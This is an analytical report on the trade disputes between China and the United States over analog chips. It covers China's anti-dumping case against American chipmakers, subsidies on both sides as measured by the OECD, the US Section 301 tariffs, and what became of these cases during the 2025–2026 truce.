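Discounts of that size look surprising given Texas Instruments' accounts. In the last quarter of 2024, the company's gross margin was 58 percent, so a chip that it sold for $1 cost about 42 cents to make on average. If an interface chip with typical costs sold for $1 in the United States and 25 cents in China, a dumping margin of 300 percent, the company would have lost 17 cents on each one it sold in China. It could have accepted such a loss, because much of the cost of a chip is the factory itself, and a company with idle machines may prefer a low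 price to no sale. Such a loss would also fit the accusation in the Chinese trade press that the company sold below cost.

The price history raises a further doubt. If American prices stayed the same from 2022 to 2024 while Chinese prices fell by 52 percent, interface chips were already selling in China for about half the American price in 2022. Texas Instruments didn't have enough chips for its Chinese customers during the shortage, so it had little reason to give them such a discount.

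The association may have arrived at such a large margin by comparing American small-order prices with Chinese bulk prices. Distributors charge far more per chip on an order of a hundred than a manufacturer charges a carmaker on an order of a million, so this comparison would produce an enormous margin even without dumping. The sales and cost data that MOFCOM requested from the American companies in October 2025 would be a much better basis for calculating the margin.

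None of this rules out a smaller margin. Texas Instruments (2025) told analysts in October 2025 that its prices for the same products were falling by a low single-digit percentage that year. The petition shows a 52 percent fall. The company's figure is worldwide and covers a later period, but the gap is so large that prices in China may well have moved differently from prices elsewhere.

### The analog price war

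The price war followed a shortage in which Texas Instruments could not meet Chinese demand. Its chief executive, Haviv Ilan, told analysts in January 2025 that supply had been limited in China and that makers of personal electronics had been among the customers most affected (Texas Instruments, 2025). An analyst on the same call mentioned the company's efforts to win back market share it may have lost when its delivery times were long. Some of that business had probably gone to Chinese suppliers.

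Demand then weakened. Texas Instruments' analog sales fell year over year for eight straight quarters, from the end of 2022 to the autumn of 2024. The company reported in January 2024 that car and industrial customers were using up their inventories instead of ordering more (Texas Instruments, 2024), and in October that industrial customers were still doing so (Texas Instruments, 2024). Its own inventory had grown to $4.5 billion by the end of 2024, enough to last about eight months.

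The May 2023 price cuts came roughly six months into this downturn. Tom's Hardware's *China launches anti-dumping probe into U.S. analog chips* attributes the fall in prices both to the company's defence of its Chinese market share and to a general glut of mature-node chips, which the article suggests may complicate Beijing's case.

The glut fits the start of the price fall well, but it does not explain why American companies sold more. Most suppliers should sell less while customers use up their stocks, and other foreign suppliers did, but imports from the US rose by 12 percent in 2023 and 22 percent in 2024. Demand also held up in parts of the Chinese market. Texas Instruments' car-chip sales grew in the third quarter of 2024 mainly because of Chinese customers, and cars are a major use for the interface chips in the case.

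The company's price cuts fit the later figures better. Import growth sped up in the first full year after the cuts, and Chinese chipmakers' profits suffered that year. According to TrendForce, gross margins on Chinese analog chips fell by 33.41 percent in 2024. If that is a relative fall, a company with a 45 percent margin would have ended up with about 30 percent. But part of the growth in American sales was a recovery from 2022, when Texas Instruments had too few chips to sell.

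The petition's figures are less useful for testing competition among Chinese companies than for testing the other explanations. Chinese analog firms had multiplied, and most made low-end and mid-range chips that competed with one another. One of the larger Chinese designers ranked thirteenth in the country's analog market in 2024, with a share of 0.9 percent. Wei reports that fierce competition had narrowed profit margins even as local companies' sales and products improved.

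New Chinese capacity came online gradually, so it could have added to the pressure throughout the period, but it does not easily explain a sudden price cut in May 2023. It also cannot explain why American suppliers gained on European and Asian ones, since all faced the same new Chinese competitors.

The petition's evidence has a small mismatch. Gate drivers had a larger alleged dumping margin than interface chips, and the two sample gate drivers had steeper price falls. Yet Chinese chipmakers' margins on gate drivers fell by 22.68 percent in 2024, compared with 38.76 percent on interface chips. If American prices were the main cause of the damage, margins on gate drivers should probably have fallen more. Differences in costs, or in how many Chinese firms made each product, may explain the gap.

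Chinese companies were also recovering before the association filed its petition. 3Peak, one of the best-known Chinese analog firms, more than doubled its sales in the first quarter of 2025. It attributed the growth to stronger demand and a merger, so its original business did not double. It described its gross margin as steady. SG Micro, another leading firm, told Wei in September 2025 that demand had been recovering moderately since the start of the year. The recovery does not make up for earlier losses, and both companies sell many products outside the case.

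The dates suggest that weak demand started the fall in prices and that Texas Instruments then made it worse for its Chinese rivals. That could be enough to show that American imports caused some of the injury, but not all of it. MOFCOM has to leave out the harm from weak demand and domestic competition.

### Did subsidies cause the low prices?

The CHIPS Act could have caused the price war only if its support had influenced Texas Instruments' decisions by May 2023, before any of the money had arrived.

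Texas Instruments knew that the tax credit was coming. According to MarketBeat's automated summary of the January 2024 earnings call, the company had recorded $1.4 billion in credits by the end of 2023 but had not yet received the money. A company that expects the government to pay a quarter of its factory costs may be more willing to spend heavily, build up stock and accept lower profits for a while. This is the most reasonable link between the subsidies and the price cuts, but there is no direct evidence that Texas Instruments reasoned this way.

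The subsidies were also small compared with the 52 percent fall in prices. CHIPS Act support reduced Texas Instruments' costs by $159 million in 2024. If the company had passed all of that on to customers worldwide, its prices would have fallen by about 1 percent. If it had spent it all on discounts in China, which accounts for about a fifth of its sales, its prices there would have fallen by roughly 5 percent.

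The new factories did not flood the market either. The grant supports Texas Instruments plants that were still under construction at the end of 2024, when the company was nearly 70 percent of the way through its six-year investment programme. The company had spare capacity and was cutting production at the factories it already had. Its existing plant in Lehi, Utah, was underused and mainly served its embedded-processor business, which is separate from analog chips.

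Later events also weaken the link between subsidies and low prices. Texas Instruments received far more support in 2025 and the first half of 2026 than before, yet by 2026 its prices were rising. If subsidies had been the main influence on its prices, they should have fallen. The new factories may still push prices down later, when they produce more and demand weakens, but that would be a future threat rather than the harm the chipmakers described in January 2025.

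A subsidy claim would face the timing problem for 2023 even under the looser reading of the WTO agreement, which does not require a petitioner to prove that a grant led to a price cut.

### Who would gain and lose from a duty

Chinese analog chipmakers would be the intended beneficiaries. The estimate that they might gain 2.5 billion yuan of business is based on figures Wei took from the Chinese broker Soochow Securities. Soochow started with Chinese demand of 3.5 billion chips in 2024, a third of which domestic firms supplied. It attributed 68 percent of the imports to American suppliers and multiplied that number of chips by an average price of 1.6 yuan.

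The estimate therefore equals the value of all the American chips in the case. Chinese firms would gain that much only if they replaced every one of those chips at the old price. Duties could also let Chinese firms charge more, but the estimate doesn't include that gain.

Bernstein's figures imply a larger market than Soochow's. Bernstein attributed 11.4 percent of Texas Instruments' revenue to the products under investigation. That share came to about $1.8 billion in 2024. If China buys a fifth of those products, as it does of the company's products overall, Texas Instruments alone sells about $360 million of them there, as much as Soochow's total for all American suppliers. Some of the difference may come from chips that the company makes outside the United States.

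陳 reports that Bernstein expected Silergy, Novosense, 3Peak, SG Micro and JoulWatt to benefit. SG Micro's shares rose 20 percent on the first trading day after the announcement, and shares of Belling, another analog firm, rose 10 percent. Both fell back somewhat the next day. SG Micro said the investigation had little effect on its performance, while Belling thought it could help domestic firms gain market share.

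Bernstein also pointed to the polysilicon duties, after which Chinese producers came to dominate the solar industry. The comparison probably overstates what a chip duty would do. Polysilicon is fairly uniform, so a buyer can change suppliers without redesigning a product. Chinese producers were also expanding before those duties began. An analog chip has to match a particular circuit, and Chinese firms offer far fewer of them. SG Micro had 5,900 products in 2024 and Belling about 4,560.

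Carmakers and industrial manufacturers would find it hardest to switch. Before approving a chip, they test its reliability and lifespan, which can take a long time. Many also prefer to buy a whole set of parts from one supplier. An analyst told Wei that Chinese chips would replace imported ones on a large scale only if they matched them in performance, stability and technical support.

Even a very high duty might add only modestly to a carmaker's direct costs. At the alleged margin of 302 percent, a duty would add about 3.40 yuan to the price of the 1.13-yuan interface chip. A car with 20 of these chips would cost about 68 yuan more to build, or less than $10. A missing chip would be a much bigger problem because it can delay the whole car. Duties at that rate on all the chips in the case would total about 7.6 billion yuan a year if import quantities and prices stayed the same, but they would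 not, so the actual total would be smaller.

A duty meant to promote Chinese chips could send part of the business to other foreign suppliers, such as those in Europe, even though they had not complained. These suppliers had lost sales to American companies between 2022 and 2024, and many already had products that carmakers had approved. Some customers would find it easier to switch to a chip from a European factory of Infineon or STMicroelectronics than to one from a new Chinese supplier.

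### Prices and supply in 2026

The market the association described had largely disappeared by mid-2026. *Texas Instruments sees China EV surge and rising analog prices* (Chen, 2026) reported that Texas Instruments had raised analog prices for the first time in years. It notified customers of increases in March and May, and a letter announcing a third round leaked on 1 September, according to Shanghai Securities News's *今年第三轮！模拟芯片大厂涨价* (2026). Analog Devices planned its second round of the year for 13 September, with increases of up to 30 percent on some products.

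Chinese companies raised prices too. *Beyond GPUs* (Chen, 2026) lists the power-chip maker Yangjie alongside Infineon and Texas Instruments, and *成本攀升！两家国产半导体厂商加入涨价阵营* (Securities Times, 2026) reports that two more Chinese chipmakers raised prices because of higher costs. Nations Technologies announced increases of 10 to 20 percent on some products from October, its second round of the year. A domestic industry that can raise prices repeatedly is in a much better position than the one the petition describes, although higher costs may absorb part of the increase.

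Rising costs and demand from AI caused the change. AI servers need many power-management chips, and factories prioritized these and car chips, which left less mature-node capacity for other customers. Liu (2026) reported in *Texas Instruments, NXP point to data centers and robots* that Texas Instruments' industrial sales had reached their highest level in four years. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $6.055 billion, up 28 percent from a year earlier, and its gross margin had risen to 64.2 percent, according to 杨 (2026) in *德州仪器 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 24.25 亿美元*.

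Higher prices make it harder to argue that American imports are holding Chinese prices down or that they threaten the industry with further harm in the near future. They do not by themselves show that dumping has stopped, because if a company raises its prices by 20 percent in both China and the United States, the dumping margin stays the same.

They also make a duty more costly for Chinese buyers. *Analog IC supply squeeze intensifies, ADI extends lead times* (Liu, 2026) reported that delivery times for some Analog Devices products had reached six months by July. Buyers could not count on quick deliveries from Europe either. *Chip lead times extend as cloud AI squeezes capacity* (Liu, 2026) reported 52-week waits for STMicroelectronics' microcontrollers, the small processors that run cars and appliances. Microcontrollers are outside the dumping case, but the delay suggests the company was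 short of capacity.

Chinese analog firms would also have trouble filling the gap quickly. Most design chips and pay other companies to make them, so they compete for the same crowded factories. *AI-driven chip price increases put automakers on alert as shortages stay limited* (Huang, 2026) reported that car production remained stable through one or two rounds of price increases and tighter chip supplies in the first half of the year. A high duty on American interface chips and gate drivers would have strained that supply further.

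## Chinese chip subsidies and the US case against them

The United States accused China of unfairly supporting its mature-node chipmakers 24 days before MOFCOM relayed a similar complaint about American ones. A year later, the US government upheld the accusation but set the resulting tariff at zero until June 2027.

Figures from the OECD, a policy forum of mostly wealthy countries, support the American claim that China subsidises its chipmakers much more heavily than the United States does, relative to their sales. China is right that the United States also subsidises its chipmakers. Neither government could use the other's subsidies as a defence in an anti-subsidy case, but China's support for its own chip factories could weaken a claim that American imports caused the harm to Chinese chipmakers.

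### The Section 301 case

US Trade Representative Katherine Tai opened the case on 23 December 2024. The investigation would begin with mature-node chips, including those inside products such as cars and medical devices, and would also cover wafers of silicon carbide, a material for power chips (USTR, 2024).

USTR can start a Section 301 investigation itself, so no company had to petition for the case. USTR must find that a foreign government's practices are unreasonable or discriminatory and that they burden or restrict American commerce, but it does not have to calculate a subsidy.

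China declined to hold consultations under the American law. USTR received 26 written comments and held a hearing in March 2025. In a February submission, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) complained of subsidies, discriminatory standards and government purchasing rules that favoured Chinese products.

The finding came on 23 December 2025, at the end of the 12 months the law allows. USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) counted more than 100 central and local plans for the chip industry over 25 years, with over 170 numerical targets. China's last published market-share targets were 56 percent of international sales and 80 percent of domestic sales. USTR argued that Chinese companies could meet such targets only by displacing foreign ones, and that the companies had little freedom to ignore the targets.

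The agency listed the means it believed China was using:

- large and persistent state funding, including through government investment funds;
- restrictions on foreign companies' access to the Chinese market;
- forced technology transfer and theft of intellectual property;
- opaque regulation that favours Chinese companies;
- labour practices that hold down wages.

It also objected to the dependence that Chinese dominance would create, and cited China's export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers use.

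The notice is much weaker on harm. It gives no figures for Chinese factory capacity, chip prices or lost American sales, no estimate of the subsidies, and no date for the 56 percent target. These are large gaps for a case that began with mature-node chips. USTR offered no more evidence on prices than MOFCOM had in January 2025, although it described Chinese policy in far more detail.

The tariff also covers much more than mature-node chips. The product list includes processors, memory, amplifiers, transistors, wafers and purified silicon, whatever the manufacturing node. The tariff does not apply to Chinese chips imported inside products such as cars and appliances, although the inquiry was meant to cover those too.

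The new tariff started at 0 percent and will rise on 23 June 2027. USTR must announce the rate at least 30 days earlier, so by 24 May. Importers will pay it on top of an existing 50 percent tariff from an earlier Section 301 case about technology transfer. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's summary, *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors*, notes that the two tariffs cover the same semiconductor products.

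The delay let Washington meet its legal deadline without breaking the Busan truce. It also gave President Trump possible leverage if the truce failed, as Transport Topics' *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* pointed out.

### How China supports its chipmakers

The Congressional Research Service (2026) traces the current policy to plans that China issued in 2014, which appear intended to create a vertically integrated chip industry, one that covers the successive stages of production. The best-known source of money is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which invests in chip companies for the state. Its third phase began in May 2024 with about $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. That is more than the $39 billion in the CHIPS Act for factories, but the Big Fund buys shares and may get its money back, which a government usually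 doesn't when it gives grants.

How much of the Big Fund's investment counts as a subsidy depends on whose rules apply, as with Washington's stake in Intel. Suppose a state fund pays 10 billion yuan for new shares in a chipmaker, and private investors would have paid 8 billion. Under the WTO agreement, the benefit is the 2 billion yuan difference. China's own regulations on foreign subsidies count the full amount a government invests, so if another country applied the same rule to the Big Fund, all 10 billion yuan would be a subsidy.

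Local governments also offer incentives, and some hold stakes in chip companies through investment funds. State banks lend to chipmakers. The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* studied 21 large chip companies and found more than $50 billion in government support from 2014 to 2018. All 21 benefited from research support and investment incentives, but one jurisdiction accounted for most of the cheap loans and share purchases.

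That jurisdiction was evidently China. TechNode (2019) reported that the study's three largest recipients of below-market loans were all Chinese: Tsinghua Unigroup with $3.14 billion, the contract chipmaker SMIC with $695 million and the packaging company JCET with $688 million. The lenders included the Bank of China and China Development Bank. The largest recipient outside China was South Korea's SK Hynix, with $34 million.

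Chinese companies also receive tax relief and cheap land. Tax concessions saved large Chinese industrial firms the equivalent of 0.6 percent of their sales in 2024, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. BOFIT also cites an International Monetary Fund assessment that China's land subsidies are extensive. A chip factory that gets its site below the market price benefits even if it receives no cash grant.

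Nobody has a reliable total for China's chip subsidies. Researchers can collect official announcements, but ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, explains that these do not show how much the state actually spent, because China lacks American-style transparency rules for public spending.

China spent 3.6 times as much as the United States on direct support for chips from 2014 to 2023, according to one estimate reported by Tom's Hardware. The ratio has probably changed since then, but it is hard to say by how much, because the period ended before Washington had paid out most of the CHIPS Act money and the estimate leaves out the third phase of China's Big Fund.

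### What the OECD measured

The OECD avoids some of these problems by starting with companies instead of government budgets. Its database (OECD 2026), released in June 2026, covers subsidies to 525 of the world's largest industrial firms in 15 industries from 2005 to 2024. It counts government grants, tax concessions and loans on better-than-market terms.

For loans, the OECD has to estimate the market interest rate, and its choice of benchmark greatly affects the size of the estimated subsidy. On a loan of 10 billion yuan at 3 percent, the subsidy is 150 million yuan a year if the market rate is 4.5 percent, but only 50 million if it is 3.5 percent.

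Subsidies totaled $108 billion in 2024, or 1.3 percent of the firms' sales. The regional figures in the table are as reported by BOFIT, and the others come directly from the OECD.

| Companies | Period | Subsidies as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| All 525 industrial firms | 2024 | 1.3% |
| Based in China | 2024 | 3.1% |
| Based in North America | 2024 | 1.2% |
| Based in Europe | 2024 | About 0.5% |
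| Chipmakers worldwide | Long-run average | Just over 2% |
| Chipmakers based in China | 2021 and 2022 | Nearly 10% |

The gap in chips is large, but the last two rows are not perfectly comparable. The Chinese figure covers 2021 and 2022, two particularly high years, which exaggerates the gap, but the world average includes the Chinese firms, which understates it. BOFIT puts subsidies to Chinese chipmakers at more than 8 percent of sales in recent years, so those two years were not far above the usual level.

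The OECD's published summary has no separate figure for American chipmakers. One rough comparison is Texas Instruments' tax credit for 2024, which equaled 3.8 percent of its sales. That is well above the world average for chipmakers but less than half the Chinese figure. Texas Instruments was building several factories at once, so it may not be typical.

American support has also grown since the OECD's data ended, notably through the Intel deal. The OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* found that support had recently increased in most of the regions it covers, though support in China remained larger relative to sales.

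Other gaps in the data probably make Chinese support look smaller than it is. The OECD does not yet count government share purchases, the Big Fund's main form of support, and BOFIT notes that it also leaves out land. Many Chinese companies have stopped publishing detailed lists of their grants and now report a single total under "other income". By contrast, a 2021 change to American accounting rules requires companies to disclose government assistance.

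The database groups companies by where they are based, not by which government paid them. Its figures for American and European firms therefore include some support from China. Chinese firms get nearly all their support from China.

### China's objections to the data

Li reports in *China rejects OECD report on industrial subsidies as ‘one-sided’* that MOFCOM called the OECD's findings "one-sided and arbitrary" and said its definition of subsidies departed from the consensus at the WTO. The objection to the definition has some merit, because the WTO allows duties only against specific subsidies, and some of the tax breaks in the OECD's data may be open to any company that does research or buys equipment. But American, Japanese and Korean firms get most of their support through tax concessions, so a stricter definition might lower their figures more than China's.

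MOFCOM also accused the OECD of attributing Chinese companies' gains in market share "solely" to subsidies. The OECD attributed almost 60 percent of those gains to subsidies, which leaves about 40 percent for efficiency, scale and other causes. For growing firms worldwide, it attributed 22 percent to subsidies. These estimates cover all the industries together, so they are weak evidence about chips in particular.

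Zhu and Guo, economists at the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, make a more detailed criticism in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. They object mainly to how the OECD measures cheap loans. They say it treats China's benchmark lending rate as the lowest rate a good borrower could expect, when banks priced 48.8 percent of loans below that rate in March 2026. If so, the OECD would be counting many ordinary loans as subsidies. Without the loans, they argue, Chinese firms would have received no more support than manufacturers elsewhere.

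In a rough test using BOFIT's figures for 2024, the claim nearly holds for North America but not for Europe. Chinese firms received 3.1 percent, of which loans made up 1.7 percentage points. The remaining 1.4 percent is slightly above the North American total of 1.2 percent and almost three times the European total.

It is less persuasive for chips. The OECD says cheap loans do not appear very large in technology industries, which rely more on selling shares than on borrowing. So even a much lower estimate for loans would probably leave much of the gap between Chinese chipmakers and the rest.

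Zhu and Guo see this reliance on shares as evidence that China's newer industries raise money on market terms. But the state is one of the main investors in the chip industry. Zhu and Guo also sort companies into a "new" and an "old" economy partly by profitability, so it is less surprising that the new-economy companies earn more and depend less on debt.

Their figures for SMIC are still useful. Its reported subsidies fell from nearly 5 percent of revenue in 2018 to 2.3 percent in 2025, a smaller share than Texas Instruments received in 2024. But the comparison is between Texas Instruments' tax credit and SMIC's reported subsidies, and it omits any cheap loans or state investment SMIC received. A government's support can look smaller than it is when some of it comes in forms that company accounts do not label as subsidies.

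### The double-standard argument

China had made the double-standard argument before the January 2025 announcement. When the Section 301 case opened, MOFCOM replied that Washington was subsidising its own chip industry through the CHIPS Act while, as China Daily reported, exaggerating the threat from China's. Xinhua's *China opposes U.S. investigation into Chinese semiconductor industry* (2024) quoted the ministry as saying that American companies had about 50 percent of the global chip market, while Chinese-made chips had 1.3 percent of the US market.

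Those percentages describe different markets, so they cannot show how the two industries compare. Chinese companies account for 4.5 percent of global chip shipments and American ones for more than 50 percent, according to industry figures that Tom's Hardware cites. This fairer comparison still favours China's argument, and it puts China far below its target of 56 percent of international sales. But China's share may be much higher in mature-node chips, the original subject of the American case.

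MOFCOM also rejected the December 2025 finding (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US additional tariff on semiconductors from China* (2025)). The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the American charge "a textbook case of projection". Its *U.S. Probe on China's Chips Exposes Double Standard* (2026) cites a French research institute's estimate that China sells about 80 percent of its mature-node chips at home, and concludes that Chinese chips are unlikely to flood Western markets.

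That is a reasonable answer to the fear of cheap exports, but not to USTR's complaint that China is displacing foreign companies inside China. Texas Instruments makes about a fifth of its sales there. If a subsidised Chinese rival wins one of its customers in Shenzhen, Texas Instruments loses the sale even though no Chinese chip has been exported.

Washington argues that the two countries should be treated differently because of the scale and aims of Chinese support. The OECD's figures support the argument about scale, especially since they leave out state investment. The argument about aims is less clear-cut. Both governments have spent public money to make more chips at home. China went further by setting a target for its share of foreign markets, but the CHIPS Act also restricts its recipients' expansion in China, so it too was meant to shape the industry beyond US borders.

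The American position is harder to defend in a broader case that concluded on 25 November 2026. USTR (2026) found that 14 economies, including China and the European Union, had policies that created excess manufacturing capacity and burdened American commerce. It proposed tariffs of 20 percent on Chinese goods and 15 percent on European ones, according to VOA's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026). Trade Representative Jamieson Greer criticised many trading partners for practices including "fiscal and other support". Yet by the OECD's figures, large European manufacturers received less than half as much support relative to sales as North American ones in 2024.

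That case concerned wages and other policies as well as subsidies. Stan (2026) reports in *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* that China called overcapacity "a false issue".

### Why one subsidy does not excuse another

The double-standard argument has political force but would not decide an anti-subsidy case, because the rules contain no exception for an importing country that subsidises its own industry. Neither Texas Instruments in a Chinese case nor SMIC in an American one could escape duties by pointing to the importing country's own subsidies, such as the Big Fund or the CHIPS Act.

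A countervailing duty offsets a particular subsidy on a particular product. If Washington objects to Chinese support, it can open an anti-subsidy case or bring a dispute at the WTO. If investigators found a subsidy close to the OECD's highest figure for Chinese chipmakers, the American duty could be no more than about 10 percent, a fifth of the Section 301 tariff already in force. State investment and cheap land could raise the figure, but investigators would first have to measure them.

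China's subsidies matter when MOFCOM decides what caused the harm. If public money helped build Chinese factories that drove down prices, domestic competition caused the resulting losses. MOFCOM must not blame those losses on imports, a mistake it made in the electrical steel case.

For this purpose, the effect of the factories matters more than who paid for them. A new factory that adds a million chips a month to a weak market lowers prices by the same amount whether the Big Fund or private investors financed it. Evidence of subsidies is still useful because it can explain why companies kept building when prices were already falling.

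State support can also make injury from imports harder to detect. Investigators look at producers' profits, and subsidies equalled 22 percent of SMIC's net profit in 2025. A Chinese company with that much support might report healthy profits even if cheap imports had taken many of its customers. An American exporter could cite those profits as evidence that the industry was doing well, while the Chinese company could reply that it would have done much worse without subsidies.

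American companies could submit evidence of Chinese subsidies to MOFCOM, but the OECD's averages would not be enough. The companies would need to show which Chinese factories made competing chips, when those factories opened and how much they added to supply. USTR's finding did not include that information, and Section 301 did not require the agency to separate the effects of Chinese policy from those of weak demand or American companies' decisions.

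## What became of the cases during the US-China truce

The White House said in November 2025 that China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, including the anti-dumping case. MOFCOM's account of the deal contained no such promise. By early December 2026 there was no sign that MOFCOM had ruled in either of the chip cases it opened in September 2025, or had published a notice ending, suspending or extending either one.

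The dumping case passed its normal deadline on 13 September 2026. MOFCOM probably shelved it after the truce, since the ministry went ahead with a dumping case on American pecans over the same months. Two newer Chinese investigations of US policy, which began in March 2026, were still open and due to finish by 27 December.

### Two accounts of the Busan truce

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, after their negotiators had settled the main terms in Kuala Lumpur. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), issued two days later, lists each side's commitments, including that China "will terminate" its investigations of American companies that make or supply chips. It gives antitrust and anti-dumping investigations as examples but sets no date for ending them.

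MOFCOM's spokesperson did not mention chips in a reply describing the same deal. The closest statement was that the two sides had reached consensus on "the handling of individual cases involving relevant enterprises", which does not necessarily mean ending those cases. The phrase could cover the dumping case, which named four American companies, but it fits the antitrust cases better. One of these concerned Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox, and S&P Global's *Picture This* (2025) noted a Chinese ruling against Nvidia in that case.

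China's promise may not have covered the anti-discrimination case, even as the White House worded it. The case concerned US government measures such as tariffs and export controls, not the conduct of any company, so China could have kept it open without breaking that promise.

The White House also described larger Chinese concessions than MOFCOM did on other points. It said China would remove its retaliation over a US investigation into Chinese shipbuilding, while MOFCOM promised only to suspend it for a year. The White House also said new export licences would amount to the "de facto removal" of Chinese controls on rare earths and other minerals dating back to 2023, while MOFCOM mentioned only suspending the controls it had announced on 9 October 2025. The two sides may therefore disagree about the chip cases because the US generally overstated the deal, China generally understated it, or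 both.

Lowenkron (2025) attributed the news about the chip investigations to the White House alone. Three days after the fact sheet came out, Trivium China asked in *US says China will drop antitrust probes into US chip companies* (2025) whether China was really dropping the antitrust cases.

### What China put into effect

China carried out other parts of the truce quickly and openly. On 7 November 2025, MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), issued jointly with the customs service, suspended six sets of export controls until 10 November 2026. Two days later, MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025) suspended until 27 November 2026 part of a 2024 measure restricting exports to the United States of goods with both civilian and military uses.

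MOFCOM also withdrew or suspended penalties on particular American companies from 10 November. Geopolitechs' *China drops non-tariff retaliation to honor U.S. deal* lists the steps:

- It ended the penalties of March 2025, which had put 15 American companies on its export control list and 10 on its "unreliable entity" list.
- It kept in suspension the similar penalties of April 2025, which covered 16 and 11 companies.
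- It stopped enforcing the anti-dumping duty that it had extended to a second type of American optical fibre in September 2025.

The chip cases are not on the list. The optical fibre measure is the most telling item, because MOFCOM had imposed it as a trade remedy after an investigation, at about the same time as it opened the chip cases. Its inclusion shows that Beijing was willing to give up a trade remedy as part of the truce and to say so publicly. Beijing could have announced the end of the chip cases in the same way.

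Beijing may have preferred to stop work on the chip cases without announcing it. MOFCOM had presented the dumping case as a response to a petition from Chinese industry, so ending it openly as part of a deal with Washington would have suggested that it had been a bargaining tool. But MOFCOM may also have wanted to keep the cases in reserve, and its silence is consistent with either motive.

### The September 2025 cases after the truce

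The dumping case did not visibly stop when the White House said it would. American companies still had until 28 November 2025 to answer MOFCOM's questionnaires, and Digital Policy Alert recorded that the consultation closed on schedule. This is weak evidence that the case continued, since the recorded date may simply come from the original notice.

After that there is no sign of activity. A comparison with other dumping cases makes this more informative than it would be alone.

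| Investigation | Opened | Deadline | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| US analog chips (dumping) | 13 September 2025 | 13 September 2026, or 13 March 2027 with an extension | Questionnaires due, November 2025 |
| US chip policy (discrimination) | 13 September 2025 | 13 December 2025, extendable | Opening notice |
| US and Mexican pecans (dumping) | 25 September 2025 | 25 March 2027, after an extension | Deposits in August 2026, extension in September |
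| Japanese dichlorosilane (dumping) | 7 January 2026 | 7 January 2027, extendable to 7 July | Deposits in September 2026 |
| US supply-chain and green-trade policies (trade barriers) | 27 March 2026 | 27 December 2026, after an extension | Extension in September 2026 |

MOFCOM opened the pecan case 12 days after the chip case. In August 2026 it made a preliminary finding that dumped pecans had injured Chinese growers, and it required importers to pay deposits, according to MLex's *China extends dumping probe into US, Mexican pecans to March 2027* (2026). On 10 September it extended the investigation by six months. The notice, which the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai published, cites the complexity of the case and Article 26 of the anti-dumping regulations.

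MOFCOM was still investigating American goods during the truce, and it announced an extension of the pecan case two weeks before the deadline. A similar notice for chips should have appeared by 13 September. The chip case was at least as complex, so MOFCOM could easily have justified an extension. The White House's list of Chinese promises did not cover pecans, which may explain why the pecan case went ahead and the chip case apparently did not.

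The US Commerce Department's list of foreign trade cases omits the chip case, so it does not show whether the case was extended or closed. MOFCOM's register might record an extension or closure that went unreported. Even if extended, the case would have to end by 13 March 2027.

MOFCOM's silence on the anti-discrimination case is harder to interpret. The ministry's first such case, against Canada, took more than five months, and at that pace it would have ruled on American chip policy by the end of February 2026. On 23 December 2025, Washington upheld its own complaint about Chinese chips but delayed the resulting tariff until June 2027. This gave MOFCOM an obvious occasion to rule. It condemned the American finding, but there is no sign that it issued its own ruling in response.

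### What the American companies told investors

The companies' annual reports contain little information about what became of the cases. Texas Instruments' *Form 10-K* for 2025 does not mention the dumping case in its risk factors or legal proceedings sections. The company warns in general terms about trade barriers, including "tariffs specific to the products that we sell", and about China's promotion of its own chip industry.

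Analog Devices, in its report for the year to 1 November 2025, similarly warns that tensions with China could lead to additional import duties. In its discussion of tariffs, it describes the US government's April 2025 investigation into imported semiconductors but does not mention China's investigation into the company's own exports.

The companies may have believed the White House and considered the case over, or they may have thought it too small to mention. Importers pay anti-dumping duties, so a duty would not appear as a legal liability of Texas Instruments, even if it reduced the company's sales. Both reports also cover periods that ended long before the September 2026 deadline, so they cannot show whether the case continued past it.

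Texas Instruments may have had more at stake than Bernstein estimated. Customers headquartered in China, the measure Bernstein used, provided about 20 percent of its 2025 revenue, but the company says products shipped into China provided about 50 percent. The difference comes largely from foreign companies that build their products in Chinese factories. Bernstein estimated that the chips under investigation made up 11.4 percent of the company's revenue. If they made up the same share of its shipments to China, about $1 billion of sales a year would be exposed, compared with $400 million when counting only customers headquartered in China.

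The true figure is probably somewhere in between. A duty would apply only to chips whose wafers are processed in the United States, and goods that factories import for use in exports often enter China duty-free.

### The trade barrier investigations of March 2026

On 27 March 2026 MOFCOM opened two investigations into American policy, one on measures that disrupt global supply chains and one on measures that obstruct trade in green products. It announced them in Notices No. 17 and 18, under the Foreign Trade Law and its own rules on trade barriers, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

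Xinhua lists the American practices that MOFCOM said it had preliminary evidence of:

- limits or bans on exports of high-tech products to China;
- limits on investment between the two countries in key sectors;
- restrictions on exports of green products to the United States;
- delays to new energy projects;
- limits on technological cooperation related to green products.

The list does not include subsidies. The instrument mainly covers foreign measures that keep Chinese goods and investment out of other markets or withhold foreign goods from China, so it is poorly suited to the chipmakers' January 2025 complaint about cheap subsidised imports, which belongs under anti-subsidy law. But MOFCOM said the list was not exhaustive, and the item on investment could cover the CHIPS Act's limits on expanding in China. Beijing would then be objecting to the conditions attached to the US subsidies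 rather than to the subsidies themselves, as in the anti-discrimination case.

If MOFCOM found against the United States, its rules would provide for talks with the US government, a case at the WTO, or other suitable measures, so a duty would not follow automatically. The last option gives the ministry broad discretion, which the revised Foreign Trade Law, in force since 1 March 2026, expanded.

The timing of China's investigations suggests they were a reply to Washington. On 11 March the US Trade Representative opened a Section 301 investigation into excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies, including China, according to a March 2026 bulletin from Shenzhen's WTO affairs centre. China opened its own investigations 16 days later. Washington objected that China made and exported too much, while Beijing objected that the United States blocked Chinese green exports and withheld technology.

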